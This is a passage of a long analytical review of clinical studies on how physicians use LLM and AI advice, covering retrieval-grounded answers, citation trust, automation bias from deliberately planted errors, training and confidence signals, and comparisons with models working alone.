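Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a system that looks up sources before it answers. For the questions in their study, CORA searched 72 European clinical guidelines and a standard dermatology textbook, then checked whether the passages it had found were sufficient. If they were not, it searched again, up to three times. A language model, Llama-4 Scout, then chose an answer using the ten best passages and listed the ones it had used. A clinic can run this model on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere.

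The 46 physicians came from 21 countries. Three were residents, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and without reference works. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, marked each passage as supporting the answer or not, and kept or changed their own answer.

The choice of questions favoured CORA. Chanda and colleagues drew them only from the 45.5% of their question bank for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, so it might do worse on unselected questions from doctors. On the other hand, the invitations did not warn physicians that some of CORA's answers would be wrong, which may have made them more trusting.

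Accuracy rose from 70.8% (confidence interval 67.0% to 74.5%) to 82.6% (80.0% to 85.2%). Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

| | Right after advice | Wrong after advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before advice | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong before advice | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

Physicians were right 521 times out of 736 before the advice and 608 times after it, a gain of 11.8 percentage points. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers (51%) and changed 23 of their 521 right answers (4%) to wrong ones. The 4% is weak evidence of how well they resisted bad advice, because CORA agreed with most of their right answers.

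CORA was right in 171 of the 215 cases that physicians first got wrong, and physicians corrected their answer in 110 of those 171, a RAIR of 64.3% (56.9% to 71.4%). CORA was wrong in 48 of the 521 cases that physicians first got right, and physicians kept their answer in 31 of those 48, an RSR of 64.6% (51.0% to 78.4%). Physicians therefore rejected about a third of CORA's correct advice when their first answer was wrong, and followed about a third of its wrong advice when their first answer was right.

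Of the 23 correct answers that physicians changed to wrong ones, only 17 were changed after wrong advice. In the other six cases, CORA had confirmed the correct answer before the physician abandoned it. Those physicians may have misread a passage or misclicked. A study that counted all 23 changes as overreliance would overstate the harm by about a third.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

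The results look very different when the cases are split by whether the physician thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted right advice (RAIR) | Resisted wrong advice (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
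| All cases | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When clinicians perceived advice as supported, they made better use of it if it was right but were much worse at resisting it if it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues call this "grounding miscalibration", meaning that perceived support is not a reliable sign that the answer is correct. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

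Physicians were far more willing to give up their own answer when they saw support for CORA's, whether CORA was right or wrong. The two columns measure opposite behaviours, so the figures here all show how often physicians switched. When they saw support, they switched in 77% of the cases where CORA was right and 65% of those where it was wrong. When they saw none, the figures were 34% and 8%. The gap between 77% and 65% is small enough to be chance, so there is little sign that physicians could tell CORA's right answers from its wrong ones once a citation had convinced them.

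Trusting a supported answer was still sensible on average. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9% of those where a majority saw support, compared with 65.8% of the rest. In the table, either CORA or the physician, but not both, was right in 144 supported cases, and CORA was right in 121 of them. Switching to CORA's answer every time would have gained the physicians a net 98 correct answers, and they actually gained 78. Judged by accuracy alone, they deferred to supported answers slightly too little. However, the remaining errors were hard to catch because the physicians had already checked the evidence and found it convincing.

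The resistance percentages are based on 23 and 25 cases, so one different decision would change either by about four points. The intervals run from 17.2% to 52.6% with support and from 79.2% to 100% without it. The 57-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true difference could be much smaller.

The figures also do not prove that the citations caused physicians to give in. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so their view of the answer could have affected their ratings. A physician already persuaded by the answer may read a vague passage generously, while one who knows the answer is wrong will look for the flaw. A weak grasp of the disease could also explain both results, because it makes a physician more likely to accept a poor citation and to abandon a right answer that was partly a guess.

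Above every rating, Chanda and colleagues repeated an instruction to judge the passage separately from whether the answer seemed correct. They hid source titles so that physicians would not trust a passage just because it came from a famous textbook, and they withheld CORA's chosen answer from the software that highlighted relevant sentences. These steps reduce bias in the ratings but cannot remove it, and physicians often disagreed about whether the same passage supported the answer. The researchers describe their estimates of harm as imprecise and observational. They propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with evidence that supports them, evidence that only matches the topic, evidence that contradicts them, or no evidence.

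### What displayed citations do to trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with lay people, did vary the citations. The researchers asked 303 online participants to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five, assigned at random. The citations were either search results relevant to the reply or links retrieved for other people's questions.

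Participants trusted replies with citations more, even when the links were random, though they trusted replies with random links less than those with relevant ones. They trusted replies with five citations no more than replies with one. They hovered over a citation to see its address in only 193 of the 1,976 replies with citations (about 10%), and those who checked tended to trust the reply less. They may have checked because they were already suspicious, so this does not show that checking lowers trust.

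The experiment supports the idea that citations can persuade by their mere presence, but it measured stated trust, and participants had no diagnosis of their own to keep or change. Its low rate of checking is still relevant to CORA, because Chanda and colleagues made physicians rate every passage before they could continue. A busy doctor who doesn't read the passages would not notice when one failed to support the advice. In that study, resistance to wrong advice was strongest when the passages were unsupportive.

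Clinicians seem to like sources they can check. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a urology chatbot that shows references and previews of the source text. In this randomised study, 30 urologists assessed the chatbots on ten cases. They judged 73% of UroBot's recommendations correct, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. They rated the verifiability of UroBot's sources at 84% and ChatGPT's at 35%, and they trusted UroBot more. But UroBot also gave better recommendations, so the study cannot show how much of the extra trust came from the citations. It also did not test whether the urologists would have made better decisions with UroBot.

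The type of citation probably matters too. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the decision at hand. An ordinary list of links helps with the first at best. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) proposes that models attach short word-for-word quotations, because citations usually point to a whole web page or paper, which professionals may not have time to read. CORA showed its physicians the relevant text with sentences highlighted, and many still accepted passages cited for a wrong answer. Quotations would make checking faster, but a reader can still mistake a quotation on the right topic for proof.

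### Chest pain and the patient's race and sex

The chest-pain study, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), tested whether physicians would change their minds on a chatbot's advice, and whether they would do so equally for different patients. Fifty American physicians watched a video of an actor playing a retired patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a morning walk. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw a white man and the other half saw a Black woman, both reading the same script. The physicians did not know that there were two versions.

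Each physician answered four multiple-choice questions on urgency, risk and treatment. They could use any reference except an LLM for their first answers, so their initial accuracy was higher than it would have been from memory. They then read a reply that GPT-4 had written in advance for two of the questions, and could question ChatGPT freely about the other two.

| Patient in the video | Before advice | After advice | Gain, in questions out of four |
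|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% | 0.72 |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% | 0.70 |

The gains were almost identical and did not differ significantly (P = 0.88). Goh and colleagues conclude that the advice improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias. With 25 physicians in each group and one patient story, the study could have missed a modest difference. The two patients also differed in both race and sex, so opposite effects of race and sex could have cancelled out.

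Every physician received the same prepared replies, so on those questions the study tested whether physicians respond differently to the same advice. The researchers separately checked whether GPT-4 gives different advice about different patients by repeating their prompts with and without the patient's race and gender, and the recommendations stayed the same.

Physicians who saw the Black woman were 16 points more accurate before the advice and 15 points more accurate after it. The advice therefore barely changed the gap between the groups, and the study doesn't show that advice can reduce such a gap. An earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that their participants may have been more careful because a researcher was watching them over a video call.

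Much of the improvement came from a single question about what to do first. Only 12% of physicians initially chose the answer that the study counted as correct, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Another 62% preferred an urgent stress test within two to three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week. When the researchers repeated the same prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead. A study using that version might have found a smaller gain, and ChatGPT's advice might even have reinforced some physicians' preference for the stress test.

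GPT-4 also had an advantage over the physicians. It could not read images at the time, so the researchers described the heart tracing to it in words, including a subtle abnormality that some physicians seem to have missed on the image. Goh and colleagues think this made little difference, because the patient's risk score falls in the same category with or without the abnormality. But some physicians might have changed their answers because they learned of the abnormality from GPT-4's reply, and a model that had to find it in the image might not have helped them.

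### Rare orthopaedic diseases

The largest gain came in a Beijing study of diseases that most orthopaedic surgeons seldom see. For *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote one short case for each of 40 conditions in China's official catalogue of rare diseases. Forty-two orthopaedic physicians diagnosed all 40 cases from memory, then did so again later the same day with suggestions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model gave a main diagnosis, five alternatives and a brief rationale for each case, and its main diagnosis was right in 36 of the 40. The researchers warned the physicians that the suggestions might be wrong.

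Average accuracy rose after the advice from 42.2% to 68.8% among the 27 intermediate physicians and from 58.7% to 83.3% among the 15 senior ones. Every physician improved, by 17.5 to 35 percentage points. Of 1,680 pairs of answers, 808 were right both times, 435 went from wrong to right, 437 were wrong both times, and none went from right to wrong.

The count of zero losses is weak evidence that the physicians could resist bad advice, because they had few chances to be misled. Claude's main diagnosis was wrong in only four cases, and in each of those, no more than half of either group had the correct diagnosis before seeing any advice. So at most 80 of the 808 correct first answers were followed by a wrong suggestion, and the true number may be far lower. Both this study and REFINe show that accurate advice rarely does harm, but neither offers much evidence about the effects of inaccurate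 advice.

In one of the four cases, the patient had asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, an inherited disease in which a narrow chest restricts breathing. Claude's main diagnosis was wrong, but its five alternatives included the right one. After reading them, most of the senior physicians gave the right answer. Most of the intermediate physicians did not, perhaps because choosing from a list takes some knowledge of the diseases on it.

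The scoring may have enlarged the gain. Graders required almost the exact name of the disease, so they marked "dystonia" wrong when the answer was "primary hereditary dystonia". A physician who had already recognised the kind of disease could turn a wrong answer into a right one by copying Claude's more precise wording. That change would matter less to a patient than a diagnosis the physician had not considered, since either name might lead to the same specialist.

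The physicians could not look anything up before either answer, although in practice few surgeons would diagnose a rare genetic disease without looking things up. The cases also had no scans or examination findings, which suits a text-based model better than a surgeon. Li and colleagues call their results exploratory and warn that the physicians' memory of the cases from earlier in the day may have inflated the benefit. They did not record time or confidence, so the study cannot show whether physicians became more confident in the 437 answers that stayed wrong.

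### A second look without advice

Older experiments in which physicians reconsidered their diagnoses without advice give some idea of how much a second look helps. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) asked 47 residents to diagnose 16 cases quickly and then carefully reconsider each one. The residents revised only 60 of 745 diagnoses.

| | Right after a second look | Wrong after a second look | Total |
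|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 306 | 3 | 309 |
| Wrong at first | 16 | 420 | 436 |
| Total | 322 | 423 | 745 |

This table counts partly correct diagnoses as wrong. The gain was 13/745, or 1.7 percentage points. Residents corrected about 4% of their wrong answers, whereas the physicians who used CORA corrected 51%. If those physicians had reconsidered their answers without advice, at the residents' rates, they would have corrected about eight wrong answers and changed about five correct answers to wrong ones, a net gain of less than half a percentage point.

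Reconsidering helped somewhat more in a Swiss study. In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 167 physicians to four ways of returning to eight difficult cases. One group got no further instructions, and its average score rose from 0.21 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other three groups first wrote down findings for their diagnosis, findings against it, or both. The average across all four groups rose from 0.22 to 0.26 (P < 0.001), and the groups did not differ significantly. The largest rise, from 0.24 to 0.31, was among physicians who listed only findings for their diagnosis.

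That task is closer to what CORA's physicians did, since they had to weigh passages before answering again. However, the Swiss physicians had far more errors to correct. Their score rose from 0.24 to 0.31, which recovered about 9% of the points they had missed. Recovering 9% of the wrong answers in the CORA study would have raised accuracy by less than three percentage points.

Reconsidering an answer does not always improve it. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases, and when they changed it they were as likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one as to correct a wrong one. Changing answers helped more often in a licensing examination with multiple-choice questions, the format used with CORA's physicians. *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge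 examination* (Ouyang, Harik and colleagues, 2019) analysed 27,830 candidates and found that about 45% of those who changed any answers raised their score and about 28% lowered it. However, those candidates chose which questions to revisit.

In the CORA study, the physician and CORA were both wrong at first in 44 cases, and none of the final answers in those cases was right. If a second look alone often led physicians to the right answer, a few of the 44 should have improved. This evidence is imperfect because these were probably harder questions, and a wrong suggestion may have stopped physicians from thinking further. Still, like the older experiments, it suggests that reconsidering explains only a small part of the 11.8 points.

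A control group told only to reconsider would let researchers measure the effect of the advice instead of inferring it. They would randomly assign physicians to see either the advice or the same question again, and invite both groups to keep or change their answers. The effect would be the difference between the groups' final scores.

The control group would also improve the estimate of harm. CORA's physicians gave up 17 of their 48 right answers (35%) after wrong advice, while Monteiro's residents gave up 1% of theirs with no advice. Wrong advice probably caused most of that difference, but physicians may be unsure about the questions that CORA gets wrong and might change their answers anyway. A control group that reconsidered the same questions without advice would show how often that happens.

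Such a group would not show whether CORA is better than a textbook. Testing that would require a third group that either reads the retrieved passages without the model's answer or looks the question up as usual. Adding this group could change the conclusion more than accounting for the second look, because the control doctors in ALLIANCE gained 12 points by looking things up without an LLM, about as much as CORA's physicians gained with one.

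## Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

In the CORA study, only about one decision in 15 involved a correct first answer followed by wrong advice. Such decisions are rarer with more accurate models. If a model is wrong on 5% of cases, and doctors would have got half of those right on their own, only one decision in 40 tests whether they resist bad advice. A study would need 4,000 decisions to collect 100 of these.

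An ordinary trial of a good model can show that the model helps but reveal almost nothing about automation bias, because the model makes few errors. Researchers therefore plant errors. One trial from Pakistan gave 22 doctors three wrong recommendations each, so a single session per doctor could produce up to 66 encounters with bad advice. This design is less realistic because the experimenters choose how often the advice is wrong, which patients it is wrong about and how obvious the mistakes are.

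### From cockpits to prescriptions

Psychologists developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, while studying pilots whose computers had taken over more of the work of flying. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described it as a shortcut in which people act on the machine's prompt instead of looking at the evidence. They had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people. Pilots also tended to remember seeing cues they had expected but that had never appeared, so asking people afterwards whether they checked is unreliable.

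Skitka's flight-simulator experiment tested wrong instructions as well as missed events. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right, yet on average they followed 3.92 of the six instructions that the gauges contradicted. They did so even though they underrated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. Students who thought it gave wrong instructions more often made fewer errors.

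Lyell and colleagues cite studies that found omission errors with programs that mark suspicious areas on mammograms, and commission errors with automated readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs). In another study they cite, general practitioners changed correct prescriptions to incorrect ones after wrong advice. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of such errors in practice, in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of the ECG readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

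Lyell and colleagues also describe people who follow a wrong recommendation after looking at all the information that contradicts it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". The CORA study also suggests that making a doctor open the evidence may not be enough to prevent this error.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

The best-known medical experiment of this kind did not use an LLM. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on next steps. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

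RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well. Experience mattered only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists then got more than half of the ratings wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could send a healthy woman for further tests.

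Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so the size of any harm from the wrong suggestions is unknown. Some harm is likely, though. If there had been none, inexperienced radiologists would have rated only one in five of those mammograms correctly without help, which is hard to believe unless the 12 images were exceptionally difficult.

The figures also depend on the error rate the researchers chose. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time over the 40 mammograms. If they had responded the same way to a system that was wrong once in 20 cases, they would have been right about 77% of the time.

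Two smaller imaging studies included unaided readings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in one of them, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% when an AI system failed to mark a cancer. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time looking at the cancers. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, this study had ten readers and 60 examinations, which the researchers had selected to include many AI errors.

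In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called it normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Expertise protected readers much more here than in the mammography experiment, though each group had very few readers.

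It is also unclear how much of the harm from wrong advice is specific to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Most studies that use deliberately wrong advice have no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show whether doctors trust a computer more than they would trust a colleague.

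### Wrong advice from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test of deliberately wrong advice from an LLM. Between June and August 2025, a team led from Lahore randomised 44 Pakistani doctors to two groups of equal size. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using LLMs. Each had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, conventional resources or both.

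One arm got the recommendations unchanged. For the other, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in points |
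|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top-choice accuracy | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The intervals are those in the preprint. Even at their weaker ends, the wrong advice lowered scores substantially.

These differences are averages over all six cases, and both arms received the same advice on three of them. With equal numbers of each kind of case,

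Average drop = (drop on altered cases + drop on unaltered cases) ÷ 2

If the doctors did equally well on the unaltered cases, an average drop of 14 points implies a drop of 28 on the altered ones, with an interval of roughly 17 to 39. For top-choice accuracy, the same calculation gives a drop of about 37 points.

The assumption could be wrong because the cases came in random order, and a doctor who caught an error early might have distrusted good advice later. If that had lowered scores on the unaltered cases by 4 points, the drop on the altered ones would have been 24 points, not 28.

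According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each arm chose to consult ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, a 28-point drop for the whole arm corresponds to a drop of about 40 points among them. Voluntary use is more realistic than designs in which everyone has to read the advice, and it shows that doctors can be misled by advice they choose to consult.

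The scoring weighted the top diagnosis heavily. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) registered a scheme in April 2025 that gave the top diagnosis at most two of roughly 23 points. But the trial's ClinicalTrials.gov record, which Syfrah reproduces as it stood after the trial ended in August, gives it up to 18 points. If each of a doctor's three diagnoses could earn one point for supporting findings and one for opposing findings, the new total would be 30, with 60% for the top diagnosis.

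On that reading, the 18.3-point fall in top-choice accuracy accounts for about 11 of the 14 points lost on the main score. The two results are then largely the same finding, and the wrong advice harmed the doctors' choice of diagnosis much more than the rest of their reasoning. The change in the scheme matters less for the conclusion, because top-choice accuracy taken alone also fell sharply.

### Harm or lost help

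The doctors who saw errors did worse than doctors who got good advice, but this does not show that they did worse than they would have done alone. The difference has two parts:

Score with right advice − score with wrong advice = (right advice − no advice) + (no advice − wrong advice)

The part in the first brackets is the help doctors missed because the advice was wrong. The part in the second is the harm the advice did compared with having no advice. Only the harm is automation bias, and measuring it requires a group without advice.

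The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues included scenarios without alerts, so the harm done by faulty alerts can be separated from the loss of correct ones. Students missed the dangerous drug 69.5 percentage points more often with faulty alerts than with correct ones. Of that difference, 40.8 points came from losing the help of a correct alert, and 28.7 came from students doing worse with a faulty alert than with none.

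The ChatGPT trial had no unaided arm, so nobody can divide its 28-point difference in this way. Doctors probably averaged about 57% on the altered cases, 28 points below the 84.9% in the arm with unchanged advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, similar doctors averaged 42.6% without a model. The two averages are not really comparable, because the scoring differed and the cases may have too, but they leave open the possibility that doctors who saw wrong advice did no worse than they would have alone. The preprint's conclusion that the errors lowered performance "by inducing automation bias" therefore goes further than the trial's design allows.

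Wrong advice probably does some harm, because studies with an unaided baseline have usually found it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. It also reports that right advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, which presumably refers to the odds.

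A trial could also look for harm by counting how often doctors gave the diagnosis the experimenters had planted. Doctors who have been misled will tend to give that diagnosis, whereas those who know too little to solve the case may give any of several wrong answers. The Lahore researchers described their marking scheme as designed to detect uncritical acceptance of errors. As registered, however, it gives points only for correct answers, so a doctor who copied the planted diagnosis would score the same as one who made an unrelated mistake.

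Cusacovich and colleagues counted matching diagnoses in their simulated consultations, but the assistant made too few errors of its own for them to estimate the harm precisely. A planted-error trial with an unaided arm would give a more precise estimate, since the researchers could plant enough errors.

### Why REFINe's participants rarely lost a right answer

In REFINe, participants changed only about one of their 69 right answers to a wrong one after seeing GPT-5's suggestions, which seems to conflict with a drop of 28 points. This is probably mostly because GPT-5 was so often right. Even on the cases that participants first got wrong, its suggestions included the right diagnosis about 89% of the time (178 of roughly 200). If it was at least as accurate on the cases they first got right, which were presumably easier, participants received wrong advice on no more than about seven or eight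 of those 69.

CORA's physicians kept 65% of their right answers in that situation. At that rate, REFINe's participants would have lost two or three of their seven right answers on average, but there is nearly a one-in-four chance that they would have lost one or none. REFINe's low count is therefore compatible with CORA's result.

Committing to an answer before seeing the advice may also have helped REFINe's participants, whereas the Pakistani doctors could read ChatGPT's recommendation before forming a view. But CORA's physicians also committed first, so doing so is at best a partial safeguard.

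The planted errors probably also differed from real ones in plausibility. The Lahore researchers wrote subtle errors into advice on cases that they expected trained doctors to be able to judge. An LLM's own errors tend to occur in unusual or misleading cases, which doctors are also less likely to get right. Bad advice then has fewer correct answers to change, but each error is harder to catch. Experiments with planted errors could therefore overestimate or underestimate the harm from real ones. Some real errors are very persuasive, such as the suggestion of juvenile arthritis that 13 of the Marburg students adopted for a 20-year-old patient.

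The average loss depends on how often the model is wrong. If each wrong recommendation lowers the score on that case by 28 points, a model that is wrong on half of all cases lowers the average by 14 points, as in the trial. A model that is wrong on one case in 20 lowers it by 1.4 points, so the loss in hospitals using a good model should be far smaller than in the trial.

However, doctors may be more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes research in which people were least likely to catch a system's errors if it had generally been reliable, if they had several tasks at once and if they were at the end of a shift. A doctor who meets three errors in six cases has a good chance of noticing one and becoming suspicious, but has little reason to check ChatGPT's next answer after seeing it be right 50 times in a row. So planted-error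 trials probably exaggerate how often doctors are misled in practice, but they may underestimate how likely doctors are to miss a single rare error.

### Whether training protects doctors

Every doctor in the ChatGPT trial had taken the 20-hour course, and the errors still lowered their scores on the altered cases by 28 points, so such a course does not make doctors immune to wrong advice. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

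Training could even have made doctors more likely to follow wrong advice. Doctors who have practised writing prompts and seen GPT-4o solve difficult cases may trust it more than doctors who have hardly used it. Researchers could test this by delaying the course for a random half of the doctors, then giving some doctors in each half right advice, some wrong advice and some none.

Skitka compared different kinds of training directly, though only in a flight simulator. In the experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with an aid that gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events.

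| What the students heard in training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against their instruments | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids | 2.59 |

Students who had learned about the specific errors followed significantly fewer wrong instructions than either other group, and about a third fewer than students told only that they could check. An order to check did not help significantly, nor did the word "Verify" beside every instruction or a second crew member. Even the best-trained students followed 43% of the wrong instructions only minutes after their training.

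No form of training reduced omission errors. The equivalent in diagnosis would be failing to consider a disease because the model left it out. This may be harder to prevent than accepting a wrong diagnosis, which the doctor can at least check. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study seem to have had this difficulty when GPT-4's list of five conditions was wrong.

Dratsch, quoted by RSNA, suggests showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Evidence from pilots only weakly supports accountability, since pilots who felt accountable did better but making them accountable did not help. A randomised study has since tested confidence signals with an LLM.

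The Lahore researchers ran that test in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 doctors trained in AI. Three of the six recommendations again contained errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light. The second group's average score was 7.6 percentage points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, it averaged about 15 points on those cases.

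The trial does not show whether the signals made doctors more careful or just pointed them to the errors. The ratings for each case came from three other LLMs, so a red light amounted to a second opinion that the recommendation was wrong. The researchers could separate the two effects by giving a third arm only the benchmark figure, which contains no information about individual cases.

The traffic light may also work better in the experiment than it would in a clinic. Other models can easily detect an error that a researcher has written into otherwise good advice. But when ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the same misleading details in the case may lead the other models to the same error, and the doctor would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

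## Comparisons with the model working alone

The planted-error experiments measured what happens when doctors follow a model's incorrect advice, but doctors can also lose accuracy by overruling correct advice. To find out how often they do, researchers give the model the same cases, with clinicians at most entering the prompt, and compare its score with those of clinicians who had its help.

| Trial and model | Measure | Control | Assisted | Model alone |
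|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, US (GPT-4) | Rubric score, median | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, US (GPT-4) | Rubric score, mean | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, Pakistan (GPT-4o) | Rubric score, mean | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Order of advice, US (customised GPT-4) | Rubric score, mean | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
| Published case reports (AMIE) | Top-10 accuracy | 44.5% | 51.8% | 59.1% |
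| REFINe (GPT-5) | Top-3 accuracy | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| ALLIANCE (Prof. Valmed) | Top-1 accuracy | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Rheumatology students (GPT-4o) | Top-1 accuracy | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% |

The model alone had the highest score in six of the eight trials, though in the management trial it scored less than a point above the assisted doctors. In REFINe, assisted clinicians scored about halfway between the control group and the model, compared with only about an eighth of the way in the American diagnosis trial. The table gives GPT-4's mean score for the trial by Everett and colleagues, but its median was 89.5%, reported as 90% in the abstract.

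Some of these standalone scores come from very few answers. Goh and colleagues ran one carefully developed prompt three times on each of six cases, so the 92% is based on 18 answers. Repeating a prompt shows how much GPT-4's answers vary, but it doesn't test the model on new clinical problems. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, GPT-4 alone scored 0.9 points higher than the doctors who used it, based on five runs on each of five cases. The interval, from −7.2 to 9.0, is too wide to show that the two were equal.

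### AMIE on 302 published cases

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* used far more cases, 302 difficult reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two of 20 clinicians read each report and first listed possible diagnoses without help. One of the two, chosen at random, then used search engines and reference works, while the other could also use AMIE, Google's diagnostic LLM.

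| | Right diagnosis ranked first | Right diagnosis in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE helped clinicians list the right diagnosis, but they ranked it first only slightly more often than clinicians with search did. Clinicians with AMIE added the right diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, compared with 37 and 12 for clinicians with search. These counts imply that the AMIE group initially listed the right diagnosis in about 31% of cases and the search group in about 36%, so the seven-point difference between their final lists may understate how much AMIE helped. Both groups spent a little over seven minutes revising each list.

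AMIE always gave ten diagnoses, while clinicians working alone gave a median of six. A longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis, but AMIE's accuracy was still about 59% when the researchers cut its list to the length of the clinician's. AMIE had only the text of each report, while the clinicians could also see the images and tables. The researchers are still very cautious about using AMIE on its own, because these reports are diagnostic puzzles, unlike most clinical work.

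### How clinicians add to the model's score and subtract from it

A clinician who uses a model can raise its score by catching its errors and lower it by replacing its right answers with wrong ones:

Assisted score = standalone score + share of cases where only the clinician's final answer is right − share where only the model is right

In the CORA study of dermatology questions, the model alone was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%). Physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where the model was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. They were therefore right in 608 decisions (644 + 31 − 67), or 82.6%. Although physicians corrected a third of the model's errors and lost only a tenth of its right answers, they did worse than the model alone because it had seven times as many right answers as errors.

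At those rates, physicians using a model would do better than the model alone if it was right less than about 76% of the time, and worse if it was right more often. The rates depend on what the clinicians know. In ALLIANCE, Prof. Valmed was right far less than 76% of the time, but the doctors, most of whom were not rheumatologists, did no better with its help than it did alone.

The Marburg students beat ChatGPT because many of them overruled it on the rheumatoid arthritis case, the only one it usually got wrong. Different cases could easily have reversed the result, so this result does not show that students generally improve on ChatGPT's answers.

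### Why assisted doctors fall short

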